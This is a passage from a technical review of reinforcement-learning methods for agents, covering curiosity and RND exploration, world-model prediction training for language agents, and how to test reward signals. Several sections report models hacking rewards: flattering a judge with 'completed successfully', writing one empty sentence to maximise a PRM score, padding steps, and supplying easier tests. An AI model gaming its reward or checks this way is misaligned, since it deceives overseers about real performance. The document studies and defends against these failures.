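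Reconstructing images is riskier because the network has to encode the background even if it is unpredictable. The table shows scores out of 1,000 for a simulated walking robot. The Dreamer and MInCo rows come from *MInCo* (2025). Dreamer learns partly by reconstructing its observations, and MInCo adds protection against distractions. The imitation rows come from *DMC-VB* (2024), where agents copied expert demonstrations, so those scores test the features but not learning from rewards.

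| Agent | Plain background | Moving background |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, standing | 959 | 493 |
| Dreamer, walking | 902 | 588 |
| MInCo, standing | 974 | 964 |
| MInCo, walking | 921 | 957 |
| Imitation, features from image reconstruction | 932 | 294 |
| Imitation, features from predicting the action | 947 | 883 |
| Imitation, no separate feature training | 948 | 913 |

In the imitation test, training the features separately never helped. Features learned by predicting the action taken between two observations lost much less performance than reconstruction features, because the background doesn't help predict the action.

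Giving the predictor the agent's chosen action can also improve self-prediction. In small grid puzzles, *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that this worked better overall than predicting an average over the policy's actions. *Dueling World Models* (2026) subtracts the average prediction over actions, leaving only what each action changes. This cancels out flickering cells that behave the same whatever the agent does. In a grid world with 10 to 60 such cells, agents that planned with this method scored 0.92 to 0.93 at reaching goals, while the score of a standard feature predictor fell to 0.57.

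Subtracting the average also removes things that matter but that the agent can't influence. In the Reacher task, for example, a robot arm has to touch a target whose position doesn't depend on the arm's actions. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) keeps all the information that predicts reward, which includes the target's position. Its method had the highest average score on four of six tasks with video backgrounds, and only it and a simplified version solved the easy form of Reacher. But the method learns from rewards, so it helps less before the first success.

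A more elaborate loss is worth using only if it improves on simpler ones. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large study of distracting environments, recommends designing new objectives that provide a benefit beyond self-prediction and normalisation.

### Prediction error as a reward

To help the agent find its first reward, the trainer can pay it for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, add the reward

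$$r_t^{\text{cur}}=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where φ(s<sub>t+1</sub>) stands for the features of the next observation, φ̂ is the prediction from the current features and action, and η sets the scale. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, which pushes the agent to go elsewhere.

The choice of features matters because some things are always hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch forever. They therefore train φ by having a network predict the agent's action from two consecutive observations. The leaves don't help with this prediction, so the features don't have to include them.

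They tested the method in a maze built from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the shortest route took 270 steps, A3C alone never learned to reach the vest, while the curious agent always did. The curious agent still succeeded when white noise covered 40% of the image, but a version that predicted pixels struggled. When the route took 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs and A3C in none. In Super Mario Bros, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level before failing at a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

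Unlike an auxiliary loss, a curiosity bonus changes the reward the agent maximizes. The bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so the best policy may not stay the same. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that the bonus also keeps changing, because the predictor improves wherever the agent goes.

### Random network distillation and Montezuma's Revenge

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of the future with a simpler task. Random network distillation, or RND, starts with a network f that has random weights and never changes. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus for an observation x is the remaining error:

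$$r^{\text{RND}}(x)=\big\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\big\|^2$$

Neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they have trained on, so the error serves as a measure of novelty even though the output of f has no meaning of its own.

The agent estimates the value of the game's rewards and the bonuses separately. The bonus estimate includes bonuses earned after a "game over", so the agent can risk its life to reach a new room. The estimate for the game's rewards stops at a "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die and start again.

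On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, RND averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames of play. PPO without a bonus scored 2,497, and the average human scores 4,753. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. On Pitfall!, another game with rare rewards, RND found no positive reward.

RND also failed at plans that require giving up something now for a larger gain much later. The last two doors on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge need keys that the agent can use earlier on easier doors, and it rarely saved them. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates, though this didn't improve its game score. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stay rare in the agent's experience, so the agent keeps receiving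 bonuses for them.

### The agent that keeps watching television

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random static. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting its next observation can earn more reward by watching the television than by exploring, because the static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

The noisy-TV problem also occurs without a television. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and it scored only 400. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near the boundary the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next.

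Pathak and colleagues' features leave out a television that the agent can't control. But if the agent holds the remote, the picture helps reveal which button it pressed, so the features have to include the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this failure, which helped motivate RND.

RND solves the problem of the two rooms. Its prediction target depends only on the current observation, so once both rooms are familiar, the agent gets little intrinsic reward for seeing either, even if it can't predict which one comes next. A television showing static is harder because each screen is a new observation. RND keeps rewarding the agent for watching until its predictor learns to reproduce the random network's output on static in general.

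*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested several bonuses in a simple task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Each agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the bonus rewards | Without the noise control | With it |
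|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in Pathak and colleagues' features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND error | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Some of the drop would occur with any bonus, because the car stands still whenever the agent uses the noise control. The drop was largest with curiosity, since this noise depends on the agent's actions.

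The last row is Hou and colleagues' own method. It pays for improvement in the predictor, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 but that was long impractical to compute. If ε is the logarithm of the current predictor's squared error, the bonus is

$$r_t^{\text{LP}}=g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t$$

where g is a second network that estimates what ε would have been before the latest update. Suppose the squared error on opening a door falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The bonus is then log 4, or 1.39. The error on static may stay near 0.30 however often the predictor trains on it, so the bonus averages about zero.

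Disagreement between predictors similarly falls because, with enough data, they all converge to the same average prediction for static. With noise, the disagreement method's result is within the spread of the learning-progress runs, and without noise it explored more. It requires several predictors, while learning progress needs only two networks.

Hou and colleagues report that their agent began to get good scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND. They still describe robust exploration under noise as an open problem. *CIG* (2026) proposes a bonus based on information gain and tests it in mazes and puzzles where one of the agent's actions triggers unpredictable images, a setting where the original curiosity reward failed.

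A bonus that resists noise can still be unsafe under GRPO. When every rollout fails, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can enlarge the bonus, as happened with Wang's small bonus for prediction accuracy. RND keeps the bonus and the task reward apart with separate value estimates, which GRPO lacks. Anyone adding such a bonus to GRPO should at least omit the division and keep measuring success by the task alone.

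## Training language agents to predict their environment

A language agent can predict its environment without an extra output layer, because it already generates text token by token and the replies it gets from a database or a terminal are also text. Ordinary GRPO uses these replies only as context and trains only on the tokens the agent wrote. Several methods from 2026 also use the replies as training targets, much as UNREAL used screen pixels. They do this either alongside training on the task reward or in a separate stage before it.

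### Predicting terminal output during task training

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They added the error in predicting the terminal's output to the GRPO loss:

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

O contains the positions of all the text the agent receives, and O′ leaves out stock warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. The model already computes these probabilities when it processes a rollout, so the method needs no extra rollouts. It also learns from failed rollouts, because an error message is as good a prediction target as any other output.

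Adding environment prediction to GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.70% to 5.17%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 5.17% to 10.79%. Over five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the smaller model's gain was 11 successes. For a model that had first learned from expert demonstrations, scores were almost the same with and without prediction (7.87% and 7.64%), although prediction still helped on tasks similar to the training tasks.

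The weight λ worked best between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.2, training could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless. The added loss never directly rewards choosing predictable commands, so the collapse probably came from interference in the shared network. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) tries to limit such interference by predicting replies only to selected actions and adjusting the weight according to the reward.

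### Rewarding predictions with the right meaning

A token-level loss penalises a correct prediction in different words. Reinforcement World Model Learning, or RWML, which Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* in February 2026, scores the meaning instead:

1. The untrained agent attempts the tasks, and the trainer cuts the attempts into examples of a history, an action and the observation that followed.
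2. The trainer drops most of the examples that a quickly trained predictor already gets right.
3. The model reads the history and the action, reasons about the effect, and writes the observation it expects.
4. An embedding model turns the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers, which are close together for texts with similar meanings.
5. On ALFWorld, the prediction earns 1 if the cosine similarity of the two lists is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the model on this reward.

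Embeddings can fail to capture small but important differences, such as a missing field in a database reply, so on τ²-bench the researchers scored each predicted tool reply by how much wording it shared with the real one.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The ALFWorld agent had 7 billion parameters and the τ²-bench agent had 8 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
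|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Copying the next observation token by token | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Training on prediction alone did about as well as training on the task reward on τ²-bench, but far worse on ALFWorld. Combining the two worked best on both benchmarks. However, the combined agents also trained for longer, because they received RWML in addition to the full task-reward training.

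The predictions improved. On ALFWorld, annotators who didn't know which model had written each prediction judged that 67% contained everything critical to the task, up from 11% before training. On τ²-bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

The method is sensitive to the choice of reward and training data. When a language model graded the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, ALFWorld success fell to 3.6%, and the model gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. Keeping all the easy examples lowered success to 2.9%. About 43% of the untrained model's actions were invalid, and the environment's replies to these actions dominated the reward.

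### Prediction as practice for larger agents

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) applied the idea to a stronger model and a wider range of environments. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single observations without calling tools, then tested it directly as an agent.

Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. It also rose from 62.3% to 71.3% on BFCL v4, a function-calling test that had no counterpart in the prediction training.

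Most of the prediction reward came from a language model judge that compared each prediction with the real observation on five criteria, including factual accuracy and format. The policy learned to raise its score by adding praise to the predicted output, such as a statement that an operation had "completed successfully". In response, the team showed the judge only the prediction itself, required exact matches for content such as files, and used programs to check some predictions.

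On Terminal-Bench 2.0, among turns where the agent's reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. The original model predicted that a routing rule would apply before the server checked the recipient, and it tried various routing settings until time ran out. The trained model correctly predicted that the check came first, added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and solved the task.

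The Qwen Team calls this direct evidence that better prediction caused the gains. But each model chose when to state a prediction, so the two percentages come from different turns. A comparison before and after training also can't separate learning about the environment from other effects of the same updates.

### When the next observation leaves out what matters

A correct prediction may not help an agent much in choosing an action. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which an agent holding a cup stands at a closed microwave. If it heats the cup, the next observation is just "You heat the cup 1 using the microwave 1." The agent would benefit more from knowing that the microwave doesn't have to be open and that the cup stays in its hand, so it can go straight to the cabinet.

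The method lets the agent decide what its training target should cover. In each situation, the agent writes three rules it believes about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action. A search finds three recorded transitions relevant to each rule and question. A 30-billion-parameter model uses these transitions to correct the rules and answer the questions in a short paragraph, and the agent learns to write that paragraph. The agent then trains briefly on imitating successful attempts, followed by ordinary GRPO.

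| Preparation before imitation and GRPO | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| Predicting the next observation | 76.8 | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| Agent-authored targets | 83.1 | 90.1 | 76.6 |

These averages over three training runs support the choice of target, though some differences are close to the variation between runs. The imitation stage matters too. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 71.6% on ALFWorld with GRPO alone, 70.6% after training on agent-authored targets and only 13.2% after next-observation training. Training a small model to copy observations can damage its ability to act, and training on the task reward may not repair the damage.

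Targets written by an agent require a varied pool of transitions and an agent capable of writing them well. They can also teach false rules. Human reviewers checked 40 examples and found the facts supported in only 70% of them.

In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the agent to predict only selected parts of the next observation. They show the policy one sentence or page element at a time, measure how probable each makes the response the policy actually gave, and use those that score well above average as targets. They report that predicting whole observations, as ECHO does, sometimes did worse than reinforcement learning alone. However, their method favours whatever supports the agent's actual response, so after a bad decision it may select the detail that misled the agent.

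### An audit with wrong targets and coin flips

All these methods assume that agents improve because they learn what their actions do. In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this assumption by removing the correct information from RWML's reward. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 ALFWorld transitions, with eight predictions per example, and changed only the reward:

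- **True targets:** the reward compares the prediction with the observation that really followed.
- **Mismatched targets:** the reward compares it with a real observation from a different example.
- **Coin flip:** the prediction earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it contains.

They then tested the models on household tasks, with and without a list of the currently valid actions in the prompt. In the table, pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts. All figures are percentages.

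| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1, list | pass@64, list | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True targets | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
| Coin flip | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

With the list, mismatched targets made predictions much worse than before training but kept 89% of the improvement in pass@1. Coin flips kept 73% of it. Correct information still helped somewhat on a single attempt, but it made little difference to how many tasks the agent could solve in 64 attempts.

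Without the list, true targets gave the lowest pass@64 of the three rewards. The agent has to write a command the game accepts, and the untrained model failed in 98% of steps. This fell to 65% after training with true targets, 50% with mismatched targets and 56% with coin flips. Evidently, knowing more about what follows an action did not ensure that the agent could write a valid command.

Much of the improvement seems to come from more basic habits. With the list, failed actions fell from 63% of steps to between 14% and 20%, and steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 25% to 2% or 3%. The trained models also reconsidered their choices more often. In one case, a model trained on mismatched targets wrongly predicted that it couldn't heat an apple in the microwave. It considered the stove, decided to try the microwave anyway, and succeeded.

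Self-distillation gave a similar result. With the list, pass@1 was 29.3% when the copy of the policy received the true next observations and 26.7% when it received mismatched ones.

### How a meaningless reward can change an agent

Mismatched targets are still real observations, so the reward can teach the model what the game's replies generally look like, even though it no longer links each reply to an action.

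A coin-flip reward is independent of the prediction, so its average effect on the policy is zero. Individual updates are still nonzero, because the eight flips in a group are not all the same in more than 99% of groups. Over 622 updates, the model can move far in directions unrelated to the task.

It is unclear why random rewards should help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that they produced large gains in some model families but not in several others, and they did not help in ScalePRM's mathematics experiments. One proposed cause is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that clipping makes the output less varied when rewards are random. This explanation fits the audit poorly because Che and colleagues made only one update per batch. The policy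 had not yet moved away from the version that wrote the predictions, so clipping should rarely have applied. Their loss also included a small bonus for varied output, which may have contributed because it affects training even when the reward is meaningless.

Two further runs give an idea of how much such results vary. The researchers scored the predictions against true or mismatched targets, then shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for each example. Like coin flips, shuffled scores contain no information about which prediction is better. With the list, pass@1 was 28.4% and 31.7%, close to the 30.4% for coin flips, but pass@64 was only 71.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2% for coin flips. Part of this gap may come from the number of useful updates, because shuffling has no effect when all eight scores are equal. Chance may also contribute. The audit's uncertainty intervals come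 from resampling the tasks, so they don't cover variation between training runs, which could be large when the updates are random.

### What the audit leaves open

The audit covers only small models that were bad at the tasks before training. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the untrained model succeeded in 0.7% of attempts and the trained ones in 1.1% to 1.7%. Coin-flip targets again gave the highest pass@64, but they beat true targets by only nine of 200 tasks. On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots, coin-flip targets raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8%, a gain of ten tasks. The researchers did not train with true targets there, so we can't tell whether those would have helped more.

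A stronger agent that already writes valid commands has less to gain from better habits alone, so the Qwen results may depend more on correct content. The audit also stopped before training on the task reward, so it doesn't show whether a coin-flip stage could replace RWML in raising ALFWorld success from 81.0% to 87.9%, or whether mismatched terminal output would work in ECHO. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube study in which models with more accurate internal representations of the cube gained more from later GRPO training.

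Yu and colleagues ran their own control, training on the same data but rewarding only well-formed output. This raised ALFWorld success from 13.0% to just 15.1%. The format reward stops contributing to the updates once every output is well formed, whereas coin flips keep changing the model until the end of training. This difference could explain why the two controls' results seem to conflict. The format control therefore rules out exposure to the data and better formatting as the main cause, but not the effect of continued updates.

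Wider exploration doesn't prove that an agent has learned about its environment either. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained on prediction and then on rewards explored a wider range of states and actions, but in the audit, coin flips also led agents to consider more alternatives.

### Controls for a claim about prediction

A before-and-after comparison can show that a training recipe works. To show that it works because the agent learned to predict, a study needs controls that remove one possible cause at a time:

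| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Real observations paired with the wrong actions | The agent only learned what replies usually look like |
| Coin flips, with the same number of updates | Repeated updates changed the agent's habits |
| The same reward for every prediction | Other terms in the loss caused the change |
| More task-reward training, with equal computation | The agent simply trained for longer |
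| A starting model that already writes valid commands | The agent only learned the command format |

Each version should then go through the same task-reward training, repeated with several random seeds. Prediction accuracy should be measured on a fixed set of transitions, with a judge that was not used in the reward. Reporting both pass@1 and pass@64 also helps, because in the audit true targets ranked first on one metric and below coin flips on the other.

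If there is budget for only one extra run, mismatched targets are the best choice for a method that compares predictions with real observations. Mismatched targets keep the task, the scoring and the style of the replies, and remove only the link between an action and its result. If the agent does just as well with them, the trainer may still want to keep the recipe, but has no reason to make the targets more accurate.

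## Testing a signal before training on it, and watching the run

A score can reliably pick out good solutions and still make a bad reward, because training changes which solutions it is applied to. Testing the score on edited solutions, with a small search and in a short pilot run can expose many weaknesses before the main run. Comparing the added reward with the real outcome during training can catch many of the rest.

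### Why accuracy on ordinary solutions is not enough

Suppose a PRM scores correct solutions at about 0.9 and wrong ones at about 0.2, but gives an empty answer 1.0. The untrained policy writes an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, so a test on 1,000 of its attempts would find about one scoring mistake. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts would be an empty answer 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because an empty answer gets the largest advantage in its group and becomes more common with each update.

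*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual evaluations don't test how a fixed PRM behaves when solutions are built to maximise its score. The AUC screen for token scores has the same limitation because it also uses ordinary attempts.

A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports on eight strong reward models with benchmark scores between 55.5 and 68.5. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one was trained on the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to better policies.

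### How the score and the real result come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by this model, optimised policies against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. They use the term *overoptimisation* for what they found, which was that the large model's score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

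They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by *best-of-n* selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in the true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the true score began to fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

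Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average in quality. The other point is error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the scorer learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

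More training data for the scorer helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from and K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks making the policy worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so they did not test this limit on trained policies.

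Current models show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, it had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had reached 72%.

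The method named in the paper's title ignores a random share of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't rely on satisfying the same ones. It reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without the method, and 16.4 points when the method ignored half of the criteria.

Not every flawed score produces such a curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score, so it is always wrong but still ranks every answer correctly. For this reason, Yang and colleagues look for the point where one judge's score rises while the other's falls, and ignore the size of the gap between them.

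### Edit solutions and see whether the score moves

The easiest test to run before training is to edit existing solutions and score them again. Rewording a correct solution should leave its score about the same, while breaking its logic should lower the score sharply.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., March 2026) ran this test on two open PRMs for mathematics, each with 7 billion parameters. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step, and Skywork's estimates the chance of success. Both give scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the average change in score after each edit.

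| Edit | Desired change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | None | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | None | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question, but not in the solution | Large fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | Large fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | Large fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both process reward models (PRMs) were insensitive to wording, as they should be, but they missed different faults. Skywork's score fell little when a solution contained an invented assumption, and Qwen's hardly changed when a solution was given without a question. The paper also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but its text and summary statistics are inconsistent about which PRM handled these mismatches better.

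They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With a smaller Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mathematical mistake. The policy was too weak to solve many AIME problems from the start, so these runs mainly show that the scores could rise without a gain in accuracy.

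To find out what Skywork's PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had stayed near zero during training.

This result also shows the limits of testing a PRM by editing ordinary solutions. Rephrasing them lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02, but rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it by 0.17. The two tests used PRMs of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. The policy may also have learned phrases that the PRM overrates and that rarely occur in ordinary solutions. In a separate test, Qwen's PRM resisted an automated search for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions,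 even though it failed completely in training.

### Restructure the solution without changing the answer

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, June 2026) describes a related test that changes a solution's structure in three ways without affecting its correctness. For example, a solution might compute a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10. The first change inserts steps that only restate progress, such as "a is now defined". The second swaps steps that don't depend on each other, here the calculations of a and b. The third adds confident phrases, such as "clearly" and "by definition".

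They applied these changes to 4,687 correct and incorrect solutions. The last three columns show how often a change raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

| PRM | Correlation with correctness before the changes | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
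| Skywork | 0.41 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

The PRM with the highest correlation was also the easiest to inflate with restated steps. RLHFlow was the most stable, but its scores were only weakly related to correctness. A trainer therefore needs to measure both correlation and stability.

These results depend on how the step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues averaged them, so adding m steps to a solution with k steps changes the score by

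$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r_{\text{old}})$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average scores of the new and old steps. If a four-step solution averages 0.5, adding two restatements that score 0.9 raises it to 0.63. PURE's minimum rule would give a different result, so the test should use the same formula as the training reward.

Filtering out the manipulated solutions worked poorly. The best of three simple detectors compared the PRM's score with a language model's judgement. It found only 19% of the padded solutions and 34% of the reordered ones, and it also flagged 5–6% of unmodified solutions. Changing the reward formula so that padding adds no reward is safer.

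### Search a little, then run a pilot

Edits only test for weaknesses that the trainer has thought of. Best-of-n selection can reveal others without any training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the relationship between the reward model's score and the true score was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A practical version of the test has three steps:

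1. Sample 64 attempts at each of a few hundred tasks that have a reliable outcome check.
2. For n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, select the attempt with the highest added score from n attempts, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Read the failed attempts with the highest scores.

If success falls as n increases, the scorer already overrates something the policy does, and training would probably reinforce it. If success keeps rising, the score has passed only a weak test, because the samples can miss rare behavior that the scorer overrates. With 64 attempts per task, an empty answer that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear for only 6% of tasks.

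The next step is a pilot run with a small policy and the exact reward formula planned for the main run. A pilot of 100 steps would have been long enough to expose the failure with Qwen's PRM, but not the decline in the medical run at step 240 or PURE's collapse at step 270. If the pilot improves real outcomes, rerunning it with shuffled credits or random rewards can test whether the content of the signal caused the improvement.

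### Predicting when hacking will take over

A trainer who finds a weakness in a signal still doesn't know when, or whether, the policy will exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Policies exploited some of the biases after widely varying amounts of training, but in two settings they did not exploit the bias.

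In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when reward hacking would begin. They trained models to write programs in an environment where a model could earn full reward by supplying its own, easier tests. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit this loophole.

For each programming problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and any other result. It learns from completed training runs how reinforcing one result on one problem changes these probabilities on all the other problems. It can then simulate a new run step by step, without training a model.

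The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups. The predicted typical onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the setups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies widely between runs.

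The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of its onset. Sampling more attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because the model found the loophole sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Using SimHack, the researchers chose four problem orders that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones.

SimHack needs a known loophole and a program that can recognise its use, and Deng and colleagues did not test it on learned step scores. It also needs a lot of compute and data. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Measuring the untrained model's behaviour took about a million further attempts, more than the total from a dozen ordinary runs. SimHack is most useful for comparing many setups in one environment. The point it defines as onset is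 too late for a stopping rule, because half of the rollouts already exploit the loophole by then.

### What to log during the run

The most important measurement is performance on held-out tasks, scored by a checker that isn't part of the reward. If there is no verifier, a stronger judge from another model family can grade a sample at each checkpoint. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable every 20 steps but not for every rollout.

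Other measurements help explain why the outcome changes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run in which the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell and responses grew far too long. The model was repeating identical critiques because doing so increased its reward.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Success on held-out tasks | Falls at two checkpoints in a row | The policy is optimising the wrong thing |
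| Added reward, before weighting | Rises after success has levelled off | The scorer overrates some behaviour |
| Gap (added reward minus success, on the same scale) | Begins to rise | The same, often visible earlier |
| Steps per rollout | Rises sharply, or falls towards one | Padding, or merging steps |
| Length in tokens | Grows without more success | Repetition |
| Completion rate | Falls | The policy does not know when to stop |
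| About 20 rollouts read by a person | Empty, repetitive or irrelevant text | A hack the other measurements missed |

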